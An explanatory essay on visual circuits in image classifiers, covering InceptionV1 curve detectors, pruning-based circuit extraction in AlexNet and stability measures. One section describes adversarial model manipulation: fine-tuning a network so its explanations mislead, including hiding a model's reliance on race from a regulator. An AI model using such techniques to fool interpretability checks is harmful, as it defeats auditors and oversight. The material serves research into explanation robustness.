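# Visual circuits in convolutional image classifiers, and whether their interpretations survive deliberate changes to the model

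## What a visual circuit is and what it means to alter the model

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "school bus" or "Yorkshire terrier". Training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until most of the labels are right, but it doesn't explain why those weights work. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to find an explanation by studying the weights. For image classifiers, its main product is the visual circuit, a small part of the network that the researchers who isolated it believe detects one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's head.

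One way to test that belief is to retrain the network slightly, without much changing its accuracy, and then look for the circuit again. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, ran this test on a range of standard classifiers and found that circuits somewhat resisted one kind of retraining but not another.

### From pixels to a label

Many of these experiments use AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 that has about 60 million parameters and sorts images into 1,000 categories. A photograph enters it as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes a stack of grids and produces a new stack. Each grid is a channel, and its numbers are the channel's activations. A high activation means that the pattern the channel responds to is present at that place in the picture.

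A kernel is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, that connects one input channel of a layer to one output channel. The layer slides the kernel across the input channel, and at each position it multiplies each weight by the input value it overlaps and adds up the products. Each output channel has one kernel for every input channel, and the layer sums their results at each position.

The textbook chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* has a small worked case with two input channels and 2-by-2 kernels. At one position the first input channel holds 1, 2, 4, 5 and its kernel holds 1, 2, 3, 4, which gives 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37. The second input channel holds 0, 1, 3, 4 and its kernel 0, 1, 2, 3, which gives 19. The output at that position is 37 + 19 = 56. In general:

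output channel = bias + Σ (kernel ∗ input channel), summed over all input channels

Here ∗ is the sliding multiplication, and the bias is a single constant. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, use "filter" for the whole set of kernels that feeds one output channel, though they note that the literature sometimes treats "kernel" and "filter" as synonyms. The difference matters for circuits because their method keeps or deletes individual kernels.

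After the sum, the network sets negative values to zero. At some points it also shrinks the grids by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so channels deeper in the network depend on larger areas of the picture. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. The layers after them turn the last stack of grids into 1,000 scores, one per category, and the category with the highest score is the label.

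### Channels joined by kernels

A convolutional network can be drawn as a graph, with each channel as a dot and each kernel as a line. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as "a computational subgraph" of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. In one of its examples, a channel that responds to cars, in a middle layer of the classifier InceptionV1, takes input from earlier channels that respond to wheels and car windows. Its weights favour wheels at the bottom of the area it covers and windows at the top, so it activates strongly when windows sit above wheels. The same researchers traced a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1 in much more detail.

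A layer with 256 input channels and 256 output channels contains 65,536 kernels, but the car story mentions only a handful. Hamblin and colleagues ask what justifies the choice of connections and how much of the channel's original behaviour survives once the others are removed. They used pruning to answer this. They gave each kernel an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to the channel, then deleted the kernels with low scores and checked whether the remaining ones still reproduced the channel's activations.

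The circuit head is the channel that a circuit has to reproduce. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024), the preprint of the 2026 paper, identifies each head by its layer and channel number. For example, conv5:37 is channel 37 of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer.

Treating one channel as one detector is a simplification. Olah and colleagues say a feature can be a mixture of several channels, and some single channels respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 activates for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Hamblin and colleagues still use single channels in their pruning tests because interpretability research often analyses them, and the retraining experiments use them too.

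### Two ways of picturing a channel

A diagram of numbered channels is useless until someone finds out what each channel responds to. The usual way is to look at the images that activate it most:

x* = argmax f(x), over all images x in a set X

Here f(x) is how strongly the channel activates on image x, and "argmax" means the image for which f(x) is greatest. A channel produces a grid of activations, so f has to combine them into one number. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2024) uses the sum of the squared activations.

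The two kinds of picture differ in the choice of X. If X is a dataset, such as the ImageNet photographs these classifiers were trained on, one runs every image through the network and keeps those that score highest. These are the channel's top-activating images, which some papers call natural visualizations.

If X is every possible image, there are too many to search, so one has to construct the image that activates the channel most, called a synthetic visualization. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a procedure that starts from random noise, computes how changing each pixel would change the activation, adjusts the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. Without constraints, this tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the channel strongly but resembles nothing recognizable. Practitioners therefore add constraints, for example by blurring the image or shifting it slightly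 between steps. The finished picture reflects those constraints as well as the channel.

Dataset photographs and optimized images each partly make up for the other's weakness. If a channel's top photographs all show a bird on a branch, the channel may be responding to the bird, the branch or the blurred green behind them. Optimization helps here because a synthetic image contains only what raised the activation or what the constraints favoured. But optimization usually produces a single extreme example, whereas a dataset offers variety, including images that activate the channel only moderately.

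Both kinds are limited because the argmax in the formula discards everything except the peak. ImageNet's training set has more than a million photographs, and an interpreter typically looks at about ten of them. Nanfack and colleagues observe that this loss of information makes misreading and manipulation easier, because someone can change the picture by changing only what happens at the peak.

### Three disturbances that are easy to confuse

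Researchers use "robust" and "stable" for explanations under quite different kinds of disturbance.

Someone can change the input image without changing the network. In an adversarial example, an attacker adjusts the pixels in a photo of a school bus so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network labels it "ostrich". In a variant, the attacker keeps the label the same and changes the explanation for that one image.

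Someone can instead change the images used to find the circuit. A search for a crocodile circuit starts from a set of crocodile pictures, called the concept dataset. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding, removing or replacing a few equivalent pictures can change the resulting circuit unpredictably, and warns that a circuit found from photographs of crocodiles on land may do poorly on crocodiles in water. The model's weights stay the same in this case, so any difference between the circuits comes from the search. The paper proposes a search procedure with a mathematical guarantee against a limited number of such edits.

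Or someone can change the weights, which is the main subject here. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, introduced the idea under that name. They take a finished network and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it a little further from where it stands, with two goals at once:

total loss = classification loss + λ × fooling loss

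Training reduces a total loss that combines a classification loss and a fooling loss, and the number λ sets the balance between them. The classification loss grows as the model's predicted labels get worse, and the fooling loss grows as the explanation gets further from the one the manipulator wants.

Heo and colleagues attacked heatmaps, explanations that mark the pixels that mattered for a decision. One of their fooling losses moved the highlighting to the edge of every image. Another used images containing both an elephant and a fire engine, and made the heatmap for each object highlight the other. The edge attack lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 2% for the network's first guess and about 1% for its top five. The false heatmaps also appeared on validation images outside the training data, so the manipulator did not need to alter each image.

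Nanfack's group adopted this scheme but replaced the ordinary classification loss with a penalty for any departure from the original network's outputs. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy, since two networks can each classify 56% of images correctly without getting the same images right.

A heatmap shows only where in the image the evidence lay. A circuit is a claim about how the network computes something, with the actual weights as evidence, so one might expect it to be harder to fake. Nanfack and colleagues mention similar arguments that mechanistic interpretations are robust. Nobody had tested these arguments on whole visual circuits before their later experiments.

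### Why ask for stability at all

The last of Olah and colleagues' three claims, universality, is a conjecture about neural networks in general: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." If that is right, two networks that behave alike should contain similar circuits, and a good method should give them similar explanations. Nanfack and colleagues give this assumption as their reason for testing explanations under changes to the model.

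When Olah and colleagues proposed universality, they called their evidence for it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for the border between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. Because this evidence covers only a couple of simple features in networks trained in the ordinary way, it tells us little about a network that someone has deliberately retrained to look different inside. They also thought that circuits research could survive without universality, though it might then have to concentrate on a few important models.

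The other part of the answer is practical and does not depend on universality. Heo and colleagues imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. Rather than fix the model, the developer retrains it so that the explanation no longer shows this reliance, then gives it to a regulator who has never seen the original and so cannot compare the two. Heo and colleagues built a small version of this with a classifier trained on census-style income data. Its heatmap originally showed high importance for race and sex. After retraining, the heatmap no longer did, and accuracy was essentially the same.

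If the regulator in this story knows the race of each person in a test set, they can compare the model's predictions across groups without consulting any explanation. Heo and colleagues' claim that the regulator has no way to detect the bias therefore seems too strong. Nanfack and colleagues are more careful and assume an interpreter who lacks labels for the attribute. This limits the danger to biases that nobody has thought to label, but an auditor would most want to look inside the model to find those biases.

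A serious objection is that a retrained network may compute the label in a new way, in which case a new explanation is correct. Explanations should change under some changes to the weights. Heo and colleagues describe an earlier test in which certain heatmap methods gave much the same output even after a network's parameters were scrambled at random, which counts against those methods. A changed picture or circuit is therefore evidence of a bad method only when the channel still behaves as it did before. To tell whether this is the case, one has to measure the channel's behaviour and its pictures independently.

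### Two measures of change

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if four images activate a channel in the order A, B, C, D before retraining and A, C, B, D afterwards, five of the six pairs keep their order and one, B and C, flips, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0.

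Nanfack and colleagues apply tau to images ranked by how strongly they activate a channel, to test whether the channel's behaviour has changed. They also apply it to kernels ranked by attribution score, to test whether the circuit has changed. Even harmless fine-tuning lowers tau slightly. When they fine-tuned AlexNet without a fooling loss, tau averaged 0.969 across the channels of conv5.

Tau weighs all pairs equally, so changes at the top of the list barely affect it. If the bottom ten of 10,000 images move to the top and the rest stay in order, an interpreter looking at the ten top-activating images sees a new set. But only 99,900 of the roughly 50 million pairs have flipped, so tau is still 0.996.

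Comparing the pictures requires a separate measure. CLIP, the model from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Because it was trained on captioned pictures, it tends to give similar embeddings to images with similar descriptions. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

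For top-activating images, Nanfack's group combines these similarities into a score called CLIP-δ. They take the average similarity of a channel's original top images to one another, subtract those images' average similarity to the new top images, and divide the result by their average similarity to the original top images of the layer's other channels. If those three averages were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, CLIP-δ would be 0.4. In the harmless fine-tuning of conv5, it was 0.001.

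For synthetic visualizations, the group directly compares the images for different channels, and a rise in similarity means that those images have come to look more alike. This second use of CLIP is probably less reliable, because CLIP was trained on captioned images, few of which resemble the swirling images that optimization produces.

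## The curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1

In March 2020 Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, which made three claims about neural networks. The first was that networks consist of meaningful features, such as edges, curves and floppy ears. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits that a person can read. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They had modelled the list on an early version of cell theory that the biologist Theodor Schwann set out in 1839, and they pointed out that his third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, had turned out to be badly wrong.

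Researchers at the time disagreed even about the first claim. Some thought it obvious that channels detect meaningful things, while others believed that networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns people can't see, and that a supposed ear detector was probably a misreading. The OpenAI group chose curve detectors as a test case because they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and ear or face detectors, which many people did not. Curves are also easy to draw on a computer, and the channels that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels. The group expected the work to take a week but spent months on it.

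### Ten channels in layer 3b

InceptionV1 dates from 2014 and, like AlexNet, sorts ImageNet photographs into categories. Ten channels in its fifth layer, called 3b, respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each has a preferred orientation, so one may respond most to an arch and another to a U shape. As a curve turns away from that orientation, the channel's activation falls gradually and the activation of the next channel in the family rises. The colour and brightness of the curve make little difference. These channels are inactive most of the time. The most closely studied one, 3b:379, activates in about 11% of cases.

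The curve channels leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations they cover. *Zoom In* had described them as together covering every orientation, but the group found the gaps in later measurements. "Double curve" channels, each of which responds to curves in two quite different orientations, partly explain the gaps.

To see where the curve channels come from, one has to start at the pixels. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, went through the 1,056 channels of the first five layers and sorted them into families. The path to a curve runs through all five layers:

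1. Most channels in the first layer detect either a contrast between two colours or an edge at one angle and position. The edge detectors, known as Gabor filters, come in opposite pairs, one for dark-to-light edges and one for light-to-dark.
2. The second layer adds the members of a pair together. The resulting channels respond to an edge whichever side is dark, and its exact position matters less.
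3. The third layer joins edges end to end. About a quarter of its channels respond to a single longer line, and a few respond to tiny curves.
4. Layer 3a builds early curve detectors out of these lines and tiny curves. They also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, which the group called an echo.
5. Layer 3b combines early curves and lines into the ten full curve detectors, which have no echoes.

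### Reading a kernel as a picture

The last of these steps is the easiest to see in the weights. When an early curve channel in 3a and a full curve channel in 3b both prefer an arch, the positive weights in the 5-by-5 kernel connecting them form an arch, and the surrounding weights are zero or slightly negative. The full detector therefore activates when the early detector responds to a piece of arch at each point along a larger arch.

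In a simplified kernel with invented numbers, five of the 25 weights lie on the arch and equal 1, and the other 20 equal −0.2. If the photograph contains an arch, the early channel might have an activation of 1 at those five positions and 0 elsewhere, so the kernel contributes 5 to the sum. If the channel instead has an activation of 1 at five scattered positions, only one of them on the arch, the kernel contributes 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2.

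When the early channel responds most strongly to the opposite orientation, the weights along the arch are negative, so an upside-down curve lowers the sum. This probably explains why the echoes disappear in 3b. When the two orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arch that better matches the early channel's orientation. The whole pattern rotates with the 3b channel's preferred orientation, so someone who understands one of the ten detectors understands most of the other nine. This is a large part of why people could make sense of a circuit with around 50,000 parameters.

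The drawing is simplified. Many channels in 3b sit behind a bottleneck, a 1-by-1 convolution that reduces the previous layer to a small number of channels before the 5-by-5 convolution. The kernel in the drawing is the product of these two convolutions and leaves out the step between them that sets negative values to zero. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, call such products expanded weights and give a case where they mislead. Some channels detect the boundary of an object by a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. A fine-texture channel two layers earlier excites the boundary channel in some images and inhibits it in others. The two effects cancel in the expanded weights, so a drawing of those weights shows almost no connection where there are two strong ones.

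Researchers also have to choose which kernels to draw. Voss and colleagues generally look at the largest weights but admit that nobody knows how much of the explanation lies in the many small ones.

### Seven lines of evidence

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve channels detect curves. The arguments vary in how much they rely on visualizations of either kind, which matters for any later attempt to falsify a channel's pictures.

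| Evidence | Finding | Dependence on visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic visualization | Optimizing an image to activate the channel produces a curve | Complete |
| Dataset photographs | Strong activations go with clear curves, weaker ones with poorer curves | High for the top photographs, low for the rest |
| Drawn curves | The channel responds to computer-drawn curves near its preferred orientation | None |
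| Rotated photographs | As a photograph turns, one channel's activation falls and the next one's rises | Only in choosing the photographs |
| Incoming weights | The kernels amount to a procedure for detecting curves | In naming the earlier channels |
| Outgoing weights | Later channels for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the curve channels as expected | In naming the later channels |
| Hand-written replacement | Channels with weights set by hand respond in much the same way | None in the final comparison |

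For the synthetic visualization, the group also ran the optimization with an extra term that rewarded variety among the images, and still got curves. But such images show only what produces the strongest activations.

Dataset photographs beyond the top few cover the rest of the activation range. Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so a reader who saw only those could mistake it for a clock detector. To check, Nick Cammarata, a member of the group, hand-sorted more than 800 images from across the range into curve, imperfect curve, curve in an opposing orientation, and unrelated, without seeing their activations. Images with high activations were nearly always curves, but many of the images he sorted as unrelated also activated the channel at lower levels.

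To investigate these exceptions, the group worked out which earlier channels had contributed to the activation in each photograph, then optimized an image to show those contributions. In many cases this revealed a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. These curves may well be real, but the check uses the same technique as the synthetic visualization, so it is not independent of it. Counting only the hand labels, and weighting each image by how strongly it activates the channel, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. The group attributed the other 45% to labelling mistakes and noise, though a sceptic could reasonably want more evidence for that.

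Drawn curves give better evidence because the experimenter chooses the stimuli in advance, varies their radius and orientation, and measures the activation, without having to interpret a picture of the channel. Some simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Drawings of angles, with two straight arms and a corner, activated the channel weakly when one arm ran in the right direction, and more strongly as the corner became rounder. To spoil this test, an attacker would have to change how the channel responds to curves, which would make it a different detector.

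The test can only check hypotheses that somebody has already thought of, so a channel that also responded to a particular kind of fur would pass unless someone drew the fur. The activations were also surprisingly sensitive to barely visible changes in a drawn curve, which moved them by several standard deviations.

Circuit diagrams depend on visualizations because the numbers in a kernel mean little until someone knows what the two channels it connects detect. Researchers usually label each channel with its synthetic visualization. Voss and colleagues compare this to reverse-engineering a computer program and describe the images as "essentially automatic variable names for neurons". If one of those images is wrong, the explanation of the weights is wrong too, even though the weights haven't changed.

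The interpretation of the curve circuit depends little on optimized images. The group also tested the curve channels of earlier layers with drawn curves, and the first layer's kernels act directly on red, green and blue, so they can be viewed as small images. A patient researcher could therefore label most of the channels between the pixels and 3b without optimizing any images. Nobody has done anything comparable for the deep layers, where the channels respond to animals and objects and their interpretations depend much more on optimized images.

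For *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), Olah set the weights of a small replacement network by hand, building from edges to lines, then early curves, then full curves. Cammarata extended it. The paper compares the network's curve channels with InceptionV1's on drawn curves. The hand-written channels approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, but handled colour and texture less well.

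This shows that the procedure the group described is enough to detect curves. It doesn't show that InceptionV1 does nothing else, because the original also contains many small weights that nobody has explained. Still, this is a harder test than most explanations of neural networks are given, because a vague or mistaken account of the weights would not have produced a working detector.

Tracing a circuit this way takes months, and Hamblin and colleagues later used pruning to produce similar diagrams automatically.

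### Dog heads, cars and mixed channels

The other circuits in *Zoom In* lie deeper in the network and rest on less evidence. One detects dog heads and spans four layers. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other. A final channel takes input from both and responds to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced something this orderly, since the network could have detected a jumble of fur, eyes and snout in any arrangement. In the channels for a head with a neck, for instance, the kernels respond to the head only on the correct side.

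The car circuit begins just as neatly, with window and wheel detectors feeding a car channel that looks for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several channels that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer channels, since later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

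Superposition would explain polysemantic channels, such as the one for cats and cars, which have unrelated meanings. These channels are a serious problem for interpreting circuits. If a channel with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single kernel between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine them individually.

The first claim allowed for this from the start, since it defined a feature as a direction, a weighted combination of a layer's channels, and treated the single channel as a convenient special case. Researchers have since found ways to search for such directions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, went back to the early layers with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the activations at one position in an image as

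x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of channel activations at that position, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is present. Training penalizes using many directions at once, so only a few are active for any given x. For layer 3b, Gorton allowed eight times as many directions as channels.

Some of the directions matched the known curve channels, and others responded to curves at orientations where the family of ten had gaps. Gorton checked them with drawn curves, so this result doesn't depend on visualizations. One of the double-curve channels split mainly into three directions. Two each responded to a single curve, and the third still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty, the third direction weakened and the other two grew stronger. That fits the idea of superposition, but it also means that how the channel splits depends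 on a setting the researcher picks. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives examples but no systematic count.

The first claim has held up fairly well for directions and less well for single channels. This is a problem for most later experiments on circuits in these classifiers, because their explanations are of single channels.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

The second claim has had a harder test, although in a language model. The test is relevant here because people usually start reading a circuit from its largest weights, assuming that a large weight has an effect. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) examines that assumption in a single-layer network. The researchers rewrote the model as direct connections between tokens (pieces of words), features and predictions, and measured how removing a connection affected the model's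 errors.

In one of the researchers' examples, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to a prediction favours "utions" as the next token. Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this connection can only make predictions worse. The researchers think it exists because the model has to pass many connections through a narrow internal channel of 256 numbers, which creates some unwanted ones as a by-product. In the model as a whole, useful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output increased the model's average loss by only 0.01 nats.

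This may not apply directly to InceptionV1, which is a different kind of network doing a different task. But the expanded weights in the curve drawings also come from multiplying through a bottleneck, so the same by-products could occur there. Some large weights in the language model were helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest connections to Chinese characters and punctuation. Size alone seems to be a poor guide to whether a connection matters, so a circuit needs some other check. The hand-written curve detector partly provides one, since it works using only the connections that the explanation mentions.

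### Curves in other networks

Olah and colleagues had anecdotal evidence for universality, and earlier studies had shown that different networks develop highly correlated channels. They did not think these correlations were enough to establish universality, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated and still be different features. They wanted to find the same features over several layers of different networks, connected by the same pattern of weights.

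*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this in a quite different kind of network. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and exchanges information between them through a mechanism called attention, whereas a convolutional network slides kernels across the image. Individual units in vision transformers are even more polysemantic than those in convolutional networks, so Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find directions instead.

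The transformer's second layer contains features that respond to curves, each at its own angle, and together they cover the full circle. Colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a curve detector, and curve and line detectors combine into a third-layer feature that responds to the upper half of a curve. This sequence is close to the one in InceptionV1, although the transformer's design doesn't require it.

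The match is looser than the one Olah and colleagues asked for. The transformer has no kernels between these features to compare, so Kim and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each feature influences the next. By their own account, this captures the role of attention only indirectly. The two networks therefore assemble the features in the same order, but whether they share any finer structure is unknown. The comparison also covers only one circuit for a simple shape, where one would most expect networks trained on photographs to agree.

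For more complex features, the best recent evidence is about what networks represent, not how they compute it. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they measured how similarly its next-to-last layer represented each pair of photographs, then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. One dimension might give high values to animals, another to red things. They scored each dimension by how consistently it appeared in the other models, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

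The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically reached only 0.84, so the top scores represent substantial agreement. Human raters found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Neither the models' architecture nor their training data explained which dimensions were shared.

This supports a modest version of universality and counts against a strong one. On average, the dimensions found in only one model were just as important as the shared ones in determining which photographs that model represented as similar. A large part of what each network represents is therefore specific to that network, and most of that part is hard for people to interpret. The finding also doesn't show whether the networks share circuits, because two networks could represent the same photographs as similar using different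 weights.

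## A circuit extracted from AlexNet by pruning

Tracing circuits by hand is too slow for comparing them between networks, or between two versions of one network. The hand-traced car circuit also starts from wheel and window detectors without showing how the network detects a wheel. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) addressed both problems in *Pruning for Interpretable, Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* by treating the search for a circuit as a form of pruning.

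Hamblin and colleagues prune a network to preserve the activations of a circuit head, regardless of how this changes the predicted label. Engineers usually prune to make a network smaller while preserving its accuracy. Hamblin and colleagues first choose a head and a set of images, then score every kernel that could influence the head, which includes its own kernels and all those in earlier layers. For a head in conv5 of the standard AlexNet, there are about 185,000 such kernels. They set the low-scoring ones to zero and run the images through the pruned network to check the head's response.

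### Scoring the kernels

The search looks for a set of pruned weights θ′ that solves this problem:

minimise Σ |f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′)|, summed over the images x

subject to: θ′ has at most κ non-zero weights, and each of them equals the corresponding weight in θ

Here θ stands for the original weights, f(x; θ) is the head's activation on image x, and κ is the size limit. In the papers, "sparsity" is the share of weights kept, so a sparsity of 1 means the whole network and 0.1 means a tenth of it.

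The surviving weights must keep their original values, so retraining is not allowed. If it were, a small network could be trained to imitate the head, which would tell us nothing about how AlexNet computes it.

An exact solution is impractical because it would require trying every combination of kernels, and there are 184,756 ways to keep just 10 kernels out of 20. Hamblin and colleagues therefore estimate each kernel's importance individually and keep the highest-ranked ones.

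For the estimate, imagine a dial on each weight w that multiplies it by 1 at the start and by 0 when someone has turned it all the way down. The gradient ∂f/∂w is the rate at which the head's activation changes with the weight, so w × ∂f/∂w is the rate at which it changes with the dial. A kernel's score is the average size of this product:

score = average over the kernel's weights of |w × ∂f/∂w|

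This score, called SNIP, comes from earlier work on pruning networks before training, where it estimated each weight's effect on the loss. Hamblin and colleagues replaced the loss with the head's average activation on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each category. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradients for every weight.

Three invented kernels with two weights each show how the score works:

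| Kernel | Weights | Gradients | Products | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.2 | 0.4, 1.0 | 0.20, −0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.15, 0.03 | 0.09 |
| C | 1.0, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.03 |

If the circuit has room for two kernels, A and B are kept and C is removed. C contains the largest weight of all, but the head hardly responds to that weight. Ranking the kernels by the average size of their weights would have kept C and A and removed B.

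### How well the circuits reproduce AlexNet's channels

Hamblin and colleagues tried the method on 60 randomly chosen channels, 20 from each of AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. For each channel, they kept 13 shares of the kernels, from 99% down to 0.1%, and measured the correlation between the channel's activations in the full and pruned networks on the same 2,000 photographs.

They also compared SNIP with two other scores. ActGrad applies the same formula to the activations that a kernel produces instead of to its weights. FORCE removes kernels in ten rounds and recalculates the SNIP scores after each. All three did better than ranking kernels by the size of their weights. ActGrad was generally the best on the standard AlexNet, but the later stability tests by Nanfack and colleagues use SNIP on that network instead.

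The group repeated the comparison on a second AlexNet, which they had trained further with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero. They reasoned that a network that uses fewer kernels should contain smaller circuits. The penalty lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy from 56.55% to 53.03%. The three scores performed about equally on this network, though FORCE's correlation was about 0.08 higher at the smallest shares.

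Hamblin and colleagues used ActGrad to extract a circuit for each of the 896 channels in the last three layers. In the network with the penalty, nearly all the channels kept a correlation above 0.99 with half the kernels removed. As the share of kernels kept fell below about 20%, the channels differed more from one another. The correlation dropped quickly for some, while a few kept a high correlation with only 0.1% of their kernels.

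By the group's own count, roughly 40% of the kernels leading to a conv5 channel in this network had almost no weight before pruning, so removing half of the kernels removed only a modest number that could have had any effect. This makes the result at 50% less impressive. For the standard AlexNet, Nanfack and colleagues found that circuits with a share of 0.6 preserved the head's behaviour well, and they used that share for most of their diagrams.

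The correlation is also a looser test than the objective. If the pruned head responded to every photograph at exactly a tenth of its original strength, the correlation would still be 1, although the later layers would receive a far weaker signal. A high score therefore shows that the circuit preserves the pattern of the responses, but not necessarily their size. Hamblin and colleagues also took the absolute value of the correlation, so a head that responded in exactly the opposite way would pass too, though that is unlikely to happen.

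Very small circuits can also fail because they have no unbroken path from the image to the head. In the network with the penalty, this happened to about 6% of circuits at a share of 1% and to 81% at 0.1%. The group counted these disconnected circuits as having a correlation of 0, so the channels that survived at 0.1% are real exceptions.

### Two circuits behind one channel

Since the gradients depend on the images, the same head can have different circuits for different images. Hamblin and colleagues used this to separate the features that polysemantic channels respond to.

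One of these was conv5:9 in the network with the penalty. The researchers collected the 300 image patches that activated it most and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into two groups by how the whole layer responded. One group showed terrier faces and the other showed metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They then scored the kernels once with each group.

The circuit for terriers kept responding to terriers long after its response to cylinders had broken down, and the circuit for cylinders did the reverse. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer, where channels detect edges and colours, but differed in later layers. As a control, the researchers split the patches in half at random and extracted a circuit for each half. Those circuits overlapped heavily. The same procedure divided conv5:161 into a circuit for monkey faces and another for written text.

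The control makes this fairly good evidence that a single channel can combine partly separate mechanisms. A description of "the circuit for conv5:9" is therefore incomplete unless it includes which images were used to extract the circuit. The difference between the images was intended here, but Anani and colleagues found that small, unintended changes to the images can also alter a circuit.

### What a circuit diagram leaves out

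Hamblin and colleagues drew the whole circuit for conv3:56, a channel that survives heavy pruning, keeping 210 of the 12,864 kernels they counted for it. In the diagram, each dot is a channel and each line is a kernel. Red lines are excitatory, blue lines are inhibitory and grey lines are mixed, and wider lines have higher attribution scores. Each dot carries a synthetic image of what its channel responds to, except in the first layer, where the weights themselves are shown as a small colour picture. The diagram was still hard to read as a static image, so the group built an interactive version in which clicking on a channel isolates its connections.

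Nanfack and colleagues draw far less, showing only the top four channels in each layer, again with synthetic visualizations. Darker lines between channels mark higher scores. The diagram for a conv5 head has at most 52 lines between channels, while the circuit behind it contains about 110,000 kernels at a share of 0.6.

The faithfulness result applies to the 110,000 kernels, not to the 52 lines in the diagram, which is closer to a list of the most influential contributors. The correlation doesn't show that the few channels drawn there, such as those for wheels and windows, are enough to produce the response to a car.

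The channels that appear in such a picture depend on the share kept, the images used, the number of channels shown and the way scores are compared between layers, but the picture doesn't show these choices. When Hamblin and colleagues compared raw scores across the whole network, circuits with a share of 10% contained almost every kernel in conv1, but only 35% to 60% of them when the scores were first rescaled within each layer. Rescaling improved the match with the original head for some channels and worsened it for others, so the faithfulness test doesn't determine which version to draw.

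The image on each dot also depends on which network was used to make it. Olah's group used the full network, while Hamblin and colleagues used the pruned one so that each image reflects only the kernels in the diagram. The two images can differ for the same channel, and readers cannot tell which one they are seeing if the diagram is labeled only with the channel's number.

### Why the score can be wrong about removal

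The score is based on what happens when someone turns the dial on a weight down very slightly, but pruning turns it all the way to zero. To get from one to the other, one has to assume that the head's activation follows a straight line:

f(with w removed) ≈ f − w × ∂f/∂w

Because a convolutional network sets negative values to zero, the line often has a bend in it. Suppose a channel's activation is 2w − 1.5 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. At w = 1, the activation is 0.5 and the gradient is 2, so the formula predicts a fall of 2. The actual fall is only 0.5, because the activation can't go below zero.

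The estimate can also miss an effect. If the activation is max(0, 1 + 2w) and w = −0.6, the channel is inactive and its gradient is 0. The weight scores 0 on that image, but removing it would raise the activation to 1. This is especially likely for inhibitory kernels, because the more strongly they suppress a channel, the less a small change to them matters. Averaging over many images helps, because the channel will be close to its threshold in some of them.

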